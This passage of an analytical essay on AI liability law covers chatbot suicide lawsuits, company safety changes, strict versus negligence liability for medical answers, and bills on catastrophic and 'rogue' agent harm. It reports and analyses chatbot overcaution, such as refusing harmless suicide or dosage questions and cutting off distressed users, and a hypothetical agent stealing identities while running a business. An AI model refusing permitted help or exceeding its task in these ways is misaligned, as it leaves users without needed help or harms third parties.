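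The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, the specific needs of its intended users, and how it may change as it learns. A companion app aimed at lonely people would therefore have to meet a standard that accounts for their needs.

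The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Diagnosed depression could qualify, but ordinary sadness or heavy chatbot use would not. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company can be liable even if it was careful. It can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may remove that defense. A company releasing a chatbot now could hardly use this defense for the general risk to suicidal users, because lawsuits since 2024 have made that risk known.

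### Better answers

OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raine suit was filed that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Over the next two months it added parental controls and retrained its main model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It then compared the new version with the August version, and asked clinicians to compare the new version's answers with those of GPT-4o.

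| Kind of conversation | Fewer unacceptable answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers, August version of GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose hard conversations for these tests, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. It also defined what counted as acceptable, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the August version 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders and judged 53 percent of the answers harmful, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o. The group wants stricter rules and chose difficult prompts, but its result is a reason for someone other than OpenAI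 to repeat the October test.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations the figure was 86 percent, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1, released about four months earlier. Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless questions on the subject, so its scores don't come from refusing to discuss it altogether.

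These are real improvements in care, as far as tests can measure it. The tests don't measure how many users came to less harm, and neither company has published an estimate. The improvements can't all be credited to the lawsuits, because OpenAI was also facing bad publicity and pressure from regulators.

### Fewer users

Character.AI responded mainly by restricting who could use its chatbots, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) gives November 25 as the deadline. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users, so the change affected at most about 2 million people. The ban covered all minors, including many who were in no danger, but not adults who might have been at risk.

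Child safety advocates praised the decision, but it did not fully exclude minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would check ages, and the Kentucky Attorney General later complained that minors could still use a feature called Stories to set up romantic and explicit scenes between characters.

A year later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasizes the development costs, so lawsuits were probably not the main cause. The company listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and debts in the same range (KSL's *Character.AI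 files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026)). Those assets would not cover many large verdicts.

The app will probably survive under a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, at just over 32 million dollars. Disney would pay another 20 million dollars for a license and other assets. A court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Accounts of users under 18 are not part of the deal. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. People with claims over past conversations would then normally be unable to sue the buyer, and would have to collect from the sale proceeds or sue Google. A buyer with little money of its own may also be judgment-proof, like the company that took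 over Allied Chemical's pesticide.

OpenAI combined better safety with withdrawal. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behavior and gave those it judged to be under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults it mistook for minors could prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing, and that the company would try to reach the parents of a teenager in danger. Contacting parents is a form of care, but refusing to discuss suicide protects some teenagers and turns away others, such as one writing a story about a friend's death.

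In February 2026 OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of many of the suits, from ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but that was several hundred thousand people, and some had campaigned to keep it because they found it warmer than its successors. This withdrawal was easier to justify than closing a service with no replacement, because the newer models did better in OpenAI's tests.

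Some smaller services did close. Woebot, a therapy app that about 1.5 million people had used, shut down in June 2025, and its founder cited the cost and difficulty of meeting federal requirements. The founder of Yara AI closed his therapy chatbot later that year after concluding that it was useful for everyday stress but dangerous for people in crisis. Another therapy app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy in August 2025. Woebot and Ash withdrew because of regulation, and Yara's founder seems to have acted on his own view of the risk, so none of the three is a clear case of a company withdrawing to avoid lawsuits.

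### Refusing one message at a time

A company can select against risky users without banning anyone. Its chatbot can decline to discuss certain subjects, or answer any mention of suicide with only a telephone number. This cuts off the conversation when it might matter most to the user.

Suppose 10,000 conversations mention suicide and 100 of them would turn dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest ends 1,080 conversations, of which 990 were harmless. A company that pays for harm in the dangerous conversations but loses nothing by ending harmless ones will accept that ratio, and a much worse one. Liability for wrongful refusal could in theory correct this, but it would be very hard for someone the chatbot turned away to prove that a better answer would have helped.

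Some evidence suggests that chatbots have been poor at distinguishing which questions about suicide are safe to answer. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions, and none of the three answered the riskiest. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered barely tracked the clinicians' ratings. Gemini often refused even questions about basic statistics. The study tested single questions on models that companies have since replaced, so the problem may have shrunk.

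A chatbot's refusal can itself hurt a user in distress. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for mental health support. Several had felt rejected when a safety message cut off a conversation at a vulnerable moment, though interviews with 19 volunteers can't show how common this is. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no sign that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal, so there is little reason to think that avoiding the subject protects them.

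### Whether the conversations help

The best evidence of benefit comes from a supervised chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) compared 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, who were given a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, with 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety, considerably more than on the waiting list. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct bad answers. A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such staff. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because it provides no treatment.

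The evidence for ordinary chatbots is weaker. In a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, also published in 2025, McBain and colleagues found that about 13 percent had used AI for advice when sad, angry or nervous. Of those users, 93 percent thought it had helped, though people can be wrong about what helps them. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika in a 2024 study, and 3 percent volunteered that the app had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. However, the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died.

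Heavier chatbot use is associated with loneliness, dependence and depression. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 people and found that daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey also doesn't show whether AI use contributes to depression or depressed people use AI more.

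The studies therefore don't show whether an unsupervised chatbot prevents more deaths than it contributes to, and the earlier example depended on that comparison. A trial could help, but because suicide is rare, it would need a very large number of participants. A company with millions of distressed users has the data to run a better trial than any university could.

### Where the excluded users went

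Nobody seems to have studied what teenagers did after they lost their chats on Character.AI. Some presumably spent more time with friends or asleep. Others may have lied about their age or moved to another app. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for children, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, so most would have known of an alternative. If they moved to apps with weaker safeguards, the ban could have lowered Character.AI's liability while increasing total harm.

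The closest study is of adults on Replika, which removed erotic conversation in early 2023. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues analyzed users' Reddit posts and found that many described something like mourning a partner. The posts can't show how those people were a year later, and people who adjusted easily had less reason to write.

Better data would have to come from the companies, which know who lost access and sometimes how those people had been feeling. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will leave out people who were no longer allowed to use the chatbots.

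## AI that answers medical questions

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide or the safe dose of a common painkiller may turn away someone it could have helped. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) describes how AI that answers medical questions gives people plain explanations at any hour, including people who struggle with reading or with the language. A developer earns little or nothing from any one of these answers, but under strict liability it would have to pay whenever one led to an injury.

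The main objection to strict liability is that it makes a firm bear all the costs of an activity without paying it for all the benefits, so the firm may give up work that does far more good than harm. Ramakrishnan bases much of his defense of negligence liability on this point, and his clearest example is a question about a drug.

### The dosage question

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how readily its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a widely available medicine. Most people who ask presumably want to avoid taking too much, but occasionally someone will use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay every time that happens, he argues, it may train the model to refuse far more often than is desirable.

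Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose people ask a model a million such questions a year, and the developer earns 20 cents per answer. The average answer is worth 20 dollars to the person who asks, mostly because a few people avoid an accidental overdose. The answers also contribute to 10 million dollars of harm a year, which the developer can cut to 4 million by spending 100,000 dollars on monitoring for signs of distress. With monitoring, society's net gain is 15.9 million dollars a year. A strictly liable developer would earn 200,000 dollars but spend 4.1 million on damages and monitoring, so it would have its model refuse. Under negligence, a developer that paid for the monitoring would owe no damages, so it could let its model answer and keep 100,000 dollars.

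The argument assumes that the developer gets little of the benefit. Here it collects 20 cents of every 20 dollars, compared with 20 dollars of every 100 for the company with two groups of users. Nearly all the rest of the benefit from a medical answer goes to the person who asked, so in principle the developer could charge for it, unlike the protection a vaccine gives the neighbors. In practice, people use chatbots free or for a flat monthly fee, so a useful answer earns hardly more than a refusal. Users who are tired of refusals may switch to a rival, but the rival would face the same liability unless it had too little money to pay damages. The assumption is weaker for a diagnostic tool that a hospital buys, because the hospital can pay a price that covers the expected claims.

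The developer must also be able to control how readily its model answers. Ramakrishnan says it has substantial though imperfect control, because it can train the model on examples of good answers and write principles that shape the training data. Anthropic's principles for Claude contrast the frank help of a knowledgeable friend with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". So at least one developer expects the pressure that Ramakrishnan describes and is trying to resist it.

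It is less certain that the developer would refuse to answer. It could give the safe dose with a warning, ask why the user wants to know, or withhold the answer only from people who seem distressed. In the example, though, answering would be profitable only if such precautions cut the remaining harm by more than 97.5%, from 4 million dollars to under 100,000.

The example also assumes that every injury leads to a payment, and Menczer gives reasons to doubt this. When AI guidance harms someone, nobody outside the platform has a record of it, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. If only one injury in fifty led to a successful claim, the developer would expect to pay 80,000 dollars instead of 4 million. It would then answer the questions, and would still find the monitoring barely worth paying for. Weak enforcement can therefore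 make up for the developer not being paid for the benefits, but only by chance. Where claims are easier to prove, as when a user has saved the whole conversation, the developer would go back to refusing to answer.

Finally, negligence works as Ramakrishnan hopes only if courts can tell which answers were justified. He says that a developer that pays only when answering was unjustified has a self-interest "by hypothesis" aligned with society's. He concedes that mistaken verdicts, legal costs and pressure to settle could make developers too cautious under negligence as well, and he suggests that judges dismiss many weak claims early. A jury will see the conversation that came before a death but none of the thousands in which the same answer helped. It may also not know the average value of an answer, which is the figure it needs most. If that value were 3 dollars instead of 20, the million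 answers would leave society 1.1 million dollars worse off even with monitoring. A court that checked only the monitoring would miss this, just as it would have missed that the service was worth only 25 dollars to high-risk users.

The objection is sound for free or flat-fee chatbots if courts enforce strict liability thoroughly. The argument that a negligence rule would solve the problem is weaker, because it depends on courts knowing roughly how much the answers are worth.

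Ramakrishnan thinks it may be right to make the developer of a diagnostic chatbot pay without proof of fault if the chatbot plainly malfunctions, for instance by inventing false information. He would require proof if the chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong and the patient dies. This distinction seems sensible because better training can make a model invent less, whereas some plausible diagnoses will be wrong however good the model is. Making developers pay for those errors without proof of fault would add a cost that no amount of care removes, and in Tsoy's model that kind of cost can lower spending on safety.

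He also considers a developer that licenses a model to a university, which negligently trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient then gets the wrong diagnosis, he would hold the university responsible, not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. A developer that had to pay for such mistakes might stop licensing models for medical use, as DuPont stopped selling polymers for implants, and patients with rare diseases would lose a tool that few other companies would build.

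### Keeping strict liability and paying for the benefits

One old reply, from the English court in *Powell v. Fall*, is that an activity that can't pay for its own harm should stop. In the example with two groups of users, this rule gave the right result when the service was worth 25 dollars to the high-risk group, but the wrong one when it was worth 100 dollars. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven very useful products, such as vaccines, off the market. This is only partly convincing, because thin margins also drove vaccine makers out.

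His other answer is better. Liability affects many decisions about a product that stays on the market. Even if a chatbot earned enough to pay for all the harm it caused, its developer might still make it refuse dosage questions and keep the rest of the business. The *Powell* test would then apply to each kind of question separately, and each would have to cover its own harm from a few cents of revenue. Few people would notice the loss, since the chatbot would still be on sale.

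In 2024, Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that strict liability would slow AI down only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits. Until then, customers would pay for the harm through higher prices. For dosage questions, the price would have to rise from $0.20 to about $4.10 an answer. An answer worth $20 would still be a good purchase at that price, but many people would not pay it, because they can't tell beforehand which answer will save them from an overdose. Weil's reasoning fits products that people buy one at a time and whose value they know. His proposal also concerns harm from the inherent danger of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands, so it might not cover an ordinary wrong answer about a medicine.

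Shavell and Weil have both replied more directly, by proposing to keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. Shavell wrote in 2018 that this combination is in principle the right response to external benefits, because a careful firm under negligence still has no reason to limit a risky activity. Weil suggested in another 2024 essay that governments offer grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit other people.

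Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the developer's choice about each question. The dosage example supports this. The table shows the strictly liable developer's yearly profit or loss from these questions, assuming it monitors whenever it answers.

| What the government pays | If the model answers | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$3.9 million | 0 |
| A grant of $20 million a year | +$16.1 million | +$20 million |
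| $4 for each answer | +$0.1 million | 0 |

The grant makes the developer much richer, but refusing still pays 3.9 million dollars more than answering. Only the payment for each answer changes the decision. It works like the 12 dollars a year for each high-risk user and has the same weakness. If the answers were worth 3 dollars each, the developer would still answer to collect its 4 dollars, and society would lose. Someone could also write a program that asked a million questions and share the money with the developer.

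Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will ever pass such a finely targeted subsidy, or that any agency would have the expertise to run it. He concludes that until one exists, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits. He is right about grants and prizes, which would fund research without changing what a chatbot says about painkillers. But he may be too pessimistic about medicine, where insurers already set prices for thousands of services and could add a fee for an AI consultation. A negligence court also needs to know what the answers are worth, but it can consider one developer's policy after one injury, with evidence from both sides, while an agency would have to set payments for every kind of question in advance.

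Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that companies should be liable for what their AI writes. He points out that doctors are liable for dangerously wrong advice, and that excusing the same mistakes by AI would reward companies for replacing doctors with it. However, malpractice law is based on negligence, so a doctor who makes a reasonable mistake normally owes nothing. Treating AI and doctors alike would therefore mean applying a negligence standard to both. If AI developers paid for every wrong diagnosis and doctors paid only for careless ones, a clinic might stay with doctors even if AI made half as many mistakes.

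### How good the answers are

Patients lose more from an AI's refusal to answer when its answers are good. Ramakrishnan thinks that releasing highly advanced AI diagnosticians probably benefits society. He cites a 2024 New York Times article reporting that chatbots had beaten doctors at diagnosing illness, and a 2026 Vox article calling AI "uncannily good at diagnosis". Tests like these generally use written cases in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts, whereas someone at home with a stomach ache has to decide what to mention.

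Performance is more mixed when the AI works with ordinary people's own data. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which Google's specialized health agent outperformed its general model, Gemini, on personal health tasks, but 17 percent of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. Not every gap would hurt someone, but a company that had to pay for each resulting injury could not ignore a share that high.

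More people probably see medical answers in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one claim in nine lacks support in the sources the summary cites. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes about 10 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, since an unsupported claim can still be true, and both cover all subjects, not just health. Schneier estimates from the 10 percent rate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, which is too high because it assumes that each of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches produces a summary.

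### Missing summaries and small warnings

*Lawsuit against Google AI*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reports that Google now shows AI summaries for a smaller share of searches on sensitive topics such as medicine and finance, in some cases less than 1 percent. If so, Google had already withdrawn the summaries from most medical searches before any court made it pay for a wrong answer.

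Many medical summaries remained, and in January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of them were misleading. Summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests gave figures without explaining that the range depends on age, sex and ethnicity, so a person with a worrying result might have thought it was fine. Google removed those summaries, and Gizmodo found them gone two days later (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026).

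Google removed summaries only for specific phrases that the Guardian had flagged, not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. Google said only that it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

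Removing the summaries for two search phrases improves very little. A summary that explained how the range varies would have been better care, and it would also have helped people who worded the question differently. But the people who lost the summary still had the ordinary search results, so they lost less than they would have if a chatbot had refused to answer. Google still seems to have a commercial interest in health. According to *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026), it was allowing advertisements for certain drugs in AI Overviews by October 2026. Advertising gives Google a reason to show more summaries on medical topics, and liability would have to outweigh it.

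Companies also attach warnings. Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or check the information. In the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accuses the company of playing down the warning that its medical advice may be wrong. Even a prominent warning on every answer might do little good, because people stop reading warnings that never change.

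A warning to check the answer costs the company almost nothing and doesn't make the answer more accurate. It may still reduce the damages the company pays if a court accepts that the user knew to check. In effect, the warning makes the user responsible for checking, like the professional in De Chiara and colleagues' model, but a patient usually can't check a medical claim as well as a doctor can.

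### The Munich judgment

A German court has rejected the argument that users can check AI answers for themselves. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated May 28 and led to June headlines such as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), but it concerned neither medicine nor damages. Two related publishing companies objected to the results Google showed for the publisher's name plus the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview answered yes and described subscription traps and changing company names. It had confused the publishers with other businesses, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention them.

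The publishers complained on February 2, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Three weeks later Google asked them for more information. The court then ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

The court's main finding was that the summary was Google's own content. The AI had organized the material under its own headings and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms. Google therefore could not use the legal protections for search engines and companies that host other people's material. The court also held that a company is responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. The summary made sense by itself and carried no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would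 lose much of its value if everyone had to check all the links.

The ruling is strict only in that the rule the court applied lets a person demand an end to a violation of their rights without showing that anyone was at fault. German law normally requires fault before it awards damages for such a wrong. Google therefore has to stop repeating the claims but doesn't have to pay for the harm they had already done, so the ruling gives it much less reason to prevent mistakes in advance than full strict liability would. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the order is also only interim.

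In 2018 Germany's highest civil court accepted the external-benefit objection when it refused to make search engines check the pages they link to. It reasoned that the duty could threaten search engines, and that people can't make sense of the internet without them. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible. The judges replied that Google had offered no evidence for this and that people could find what they needed through ordinary links. They rejected the objection for summaries because they considered the extra benefit small. That is probably right for someone looking up a publisher. It is more doubtful for a patient who can't understand the medical pages behind the links, since the summary adds a plain explanation.

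After the complaint, Google seemed to take more care. The same search produced a new summary that told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, a change Google attributed to machine learning. This correction was possible partly because the publishers knew about the false claims and could point them out. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after such a notice. A notice rule would do far less for medical answers, because a patient who acts on a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong.

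Other German courts have ruled more favorably for Google. On June 1, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results because, it reasoned, users understand that the summaries draw on other websites. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, favors that view and warns that treating every answer as the company's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

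Only one case, decided in Frankfurt in 2025, involved medical information. A group of doctors argued under competition law that an AI Overview misdescribing a penis enlargement operation was taking visitors away from them. According to heise, the court considered false health information a significant risk to the public that could justify an injunction in some cases. It refused one here because the rest of the summary made the error less serious for an average reader. A patient misled by the summary would instead have had to show that it changed a decision and that the decision caused an injury.

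### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah is trying a different method, in which the state decides, before anyone is hurt, what an AI may do. It allows a company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications that treat chronic conditions.

The fixed list and the limit to renewals, where a doctor has already chosen the drug, are both forms of selection. They are fairly harmless, because patients who need anything else can still see a doctor. But they will make the AI's record look better than that of doctors who treat everyone.

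A state that let an AI write new prescriptions could loosen the supervision in stages. Suppose a physician approved every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviewed the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checked a weekly sample. These reviews should catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If none of the first 500 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. That might be acceptable for skin creams, which seldom cause serious injury, but the same schedule would be much too short for a drug that occasionally damages the liver.

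As this kind of review loosens, it matters more whose malpractice insurance pays. While a physician approves each prescription, an injured patient can blame the physician for a careless approval. Once the AI prescribes alone, no doctor has made the decision, and the company is the obvious defendant. If a physician's policy still covered the injury, the company would save little by preventing it. A policy in the company's own name would do for a small start-up what the bond did for Texas oil operators, provided the insurer charged more for an AI that made more mistakes.

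## Strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models

A state can test an AI on a few hundred patients before trusting it with more, but no trial of that size would reveal a small chance that a powerful model helps someone shut down a power grid or build a biological weapon. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that would make the largest developers pay for such disasters even if they had been careful. It would put the training and release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite.

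### A bill for disasters

The bill would apply if a frontier model kills 100 people, seriously injures or sickens 500, does more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It would cover only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a threshold each state could change. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or the model defective, and the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

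If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Companies that build products on the model, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill also voids contracts that make anyone else cover a frontier developer's losses, so developers could not demand such guarantees, as implant suppliers did.

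Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. For five years after the release, the bill would make such a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version.

One clause of the bill covers more than single disasters, because it also counts deaths and injuries that add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users contributed to 100 suicides or fatal medical mistakes in a year, its developer would be strictly liable for all of them. The objection about medical answers, that the developer pays for the harm but collects little of the benefit, would then apply to this bill too. A family would also have to show that the chatbot had caused 99 other deaths, which gives the developer a reason to settle early cases quietly.

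An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar thresholds to limit liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from suits over large disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A merely careless developer that had published its reports would owe nothing, although it would normally have to pay under existing negligence law.

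### Proposals in Congress

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers "rogue" agents, AI systems that do harmful things nobody asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make sure it does.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal court. On October 1, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as introduced, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) called it upcoming. Criminal liability is unlikely to be strict, because crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. Civil liability could be strict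 or fault-based.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Congress could do this without strict liability, for example by making negligence easier to prove.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, seems to come closest to strict liability. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but the final wording would determine whether a careful developer could avoid liability. None of the three proposals has become law.

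### Whether negligence covers the decision to release

Weil favors strict liability partly because he thinks negligence law can't cover the most important decision, whether to release a model at all. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil traces some failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil reasons that if no known precaution would have stopped the harm, a court can't name one that the developer should have taken.

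Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be careless. Besides the Pennsylvania drug case, he cites a British judge who wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He accepts that courts ignore some decisions about whether to do something. For example, a truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury blame him for that. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms about driving, and no such norm excuses releasing a dangerous AI model because its behavior is hard to predict. He thinks a developer that used this defense would invite punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous.

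Causation raises a further problem. If a developer skips a month of testing and its model later gives someone dangerous advice, the victim has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's worry that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace what happens inside a model, but replies that courts often relax this requirement. For example, when a company leaves out a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it.

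The two scholars disagree less about harm that a model causes without being directed to. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for such cases, for example when an AI agent is told to start a profitable internet business and then steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the agent's conduct would have been wrongful for a human and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from such a plain malfunction, so the developer would probably pay under his rule too.

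Negligence and strict liability differ more when a model does what a criminal asks. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the model's benefits justified its release, and the victims would get nothing, whereas under strict liability the developer would have to pay them.

Ramakrishnan has the better argument about what negligence law allows, but courts may not use it this way. He acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss such claims when they feel unqualified to decide them or think the choice belongs to legislators. No court seems to have decided yet whether a developer was negligent in releasing a frontier model.

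Courts could also apply strict liability without a new statute. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that they should treat AI as abnormally dangerous because its creators admit they don't know what it can do. But Ramakrishnan points out courts have generally refused to apply that doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than to the people who use them. Developers would probably face strict liability for misuse only if legislators imposed it.

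### One percent of a trillion dollars

Both scholars accept that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Ramakrishnan sees this as a reason to prefer negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other carries a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage but earns more. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the developer might survive a disaster if it chose the safer release, because a jury might find that it took reasonable care.

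Suppose the developer owns $500 billion and the riskier release earns an extra $1 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $5 billion with either release, so it chooses the riskier one, which adds $40 billion to the expected harm. Under negligence, if a jury would certainly find it negligent for the riskier release, it chooses the safer one as long as doing so gives it more than a one in five chance of winning in court.

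If juries nearly always blamed the developer after a disaster, it would face the same incentives under negligence as under strict liability. Strict liability therefore changes those incentives only if juries would sometimes forgive a developer after a trillion dollars of damage, which fits awkwardly with Ramakrishnan's view that juries will have little patience with developers of dangerous models.

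Ramakrishnan also gives an example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, three possible safety programs, and a risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table add the expected losses to the cost of each program, assuming strict liability.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to the developer | Total expected cost to society |
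|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but a developer under strict liability chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan says negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programs, but this is true only of the advanced program. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than an expected cost of $60 million. It would never pay $200 million for the comprehensive program, even if that guaranteed that it won every case. If courts insisted on the comprehensive program, the developer would go back to the basic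 one.

The developer's wealth matters more here than the choice of rule. With these figures, the comprehensive program becomes the cheapest choice for a strictly liable developer worth about $38 billion, or about $30 billion under the most favorable negligence rule. Some frontier developers are worth far more than either amount, so the rules would lead them to different choices mainly when the possible damage ran into trillions of dollars.

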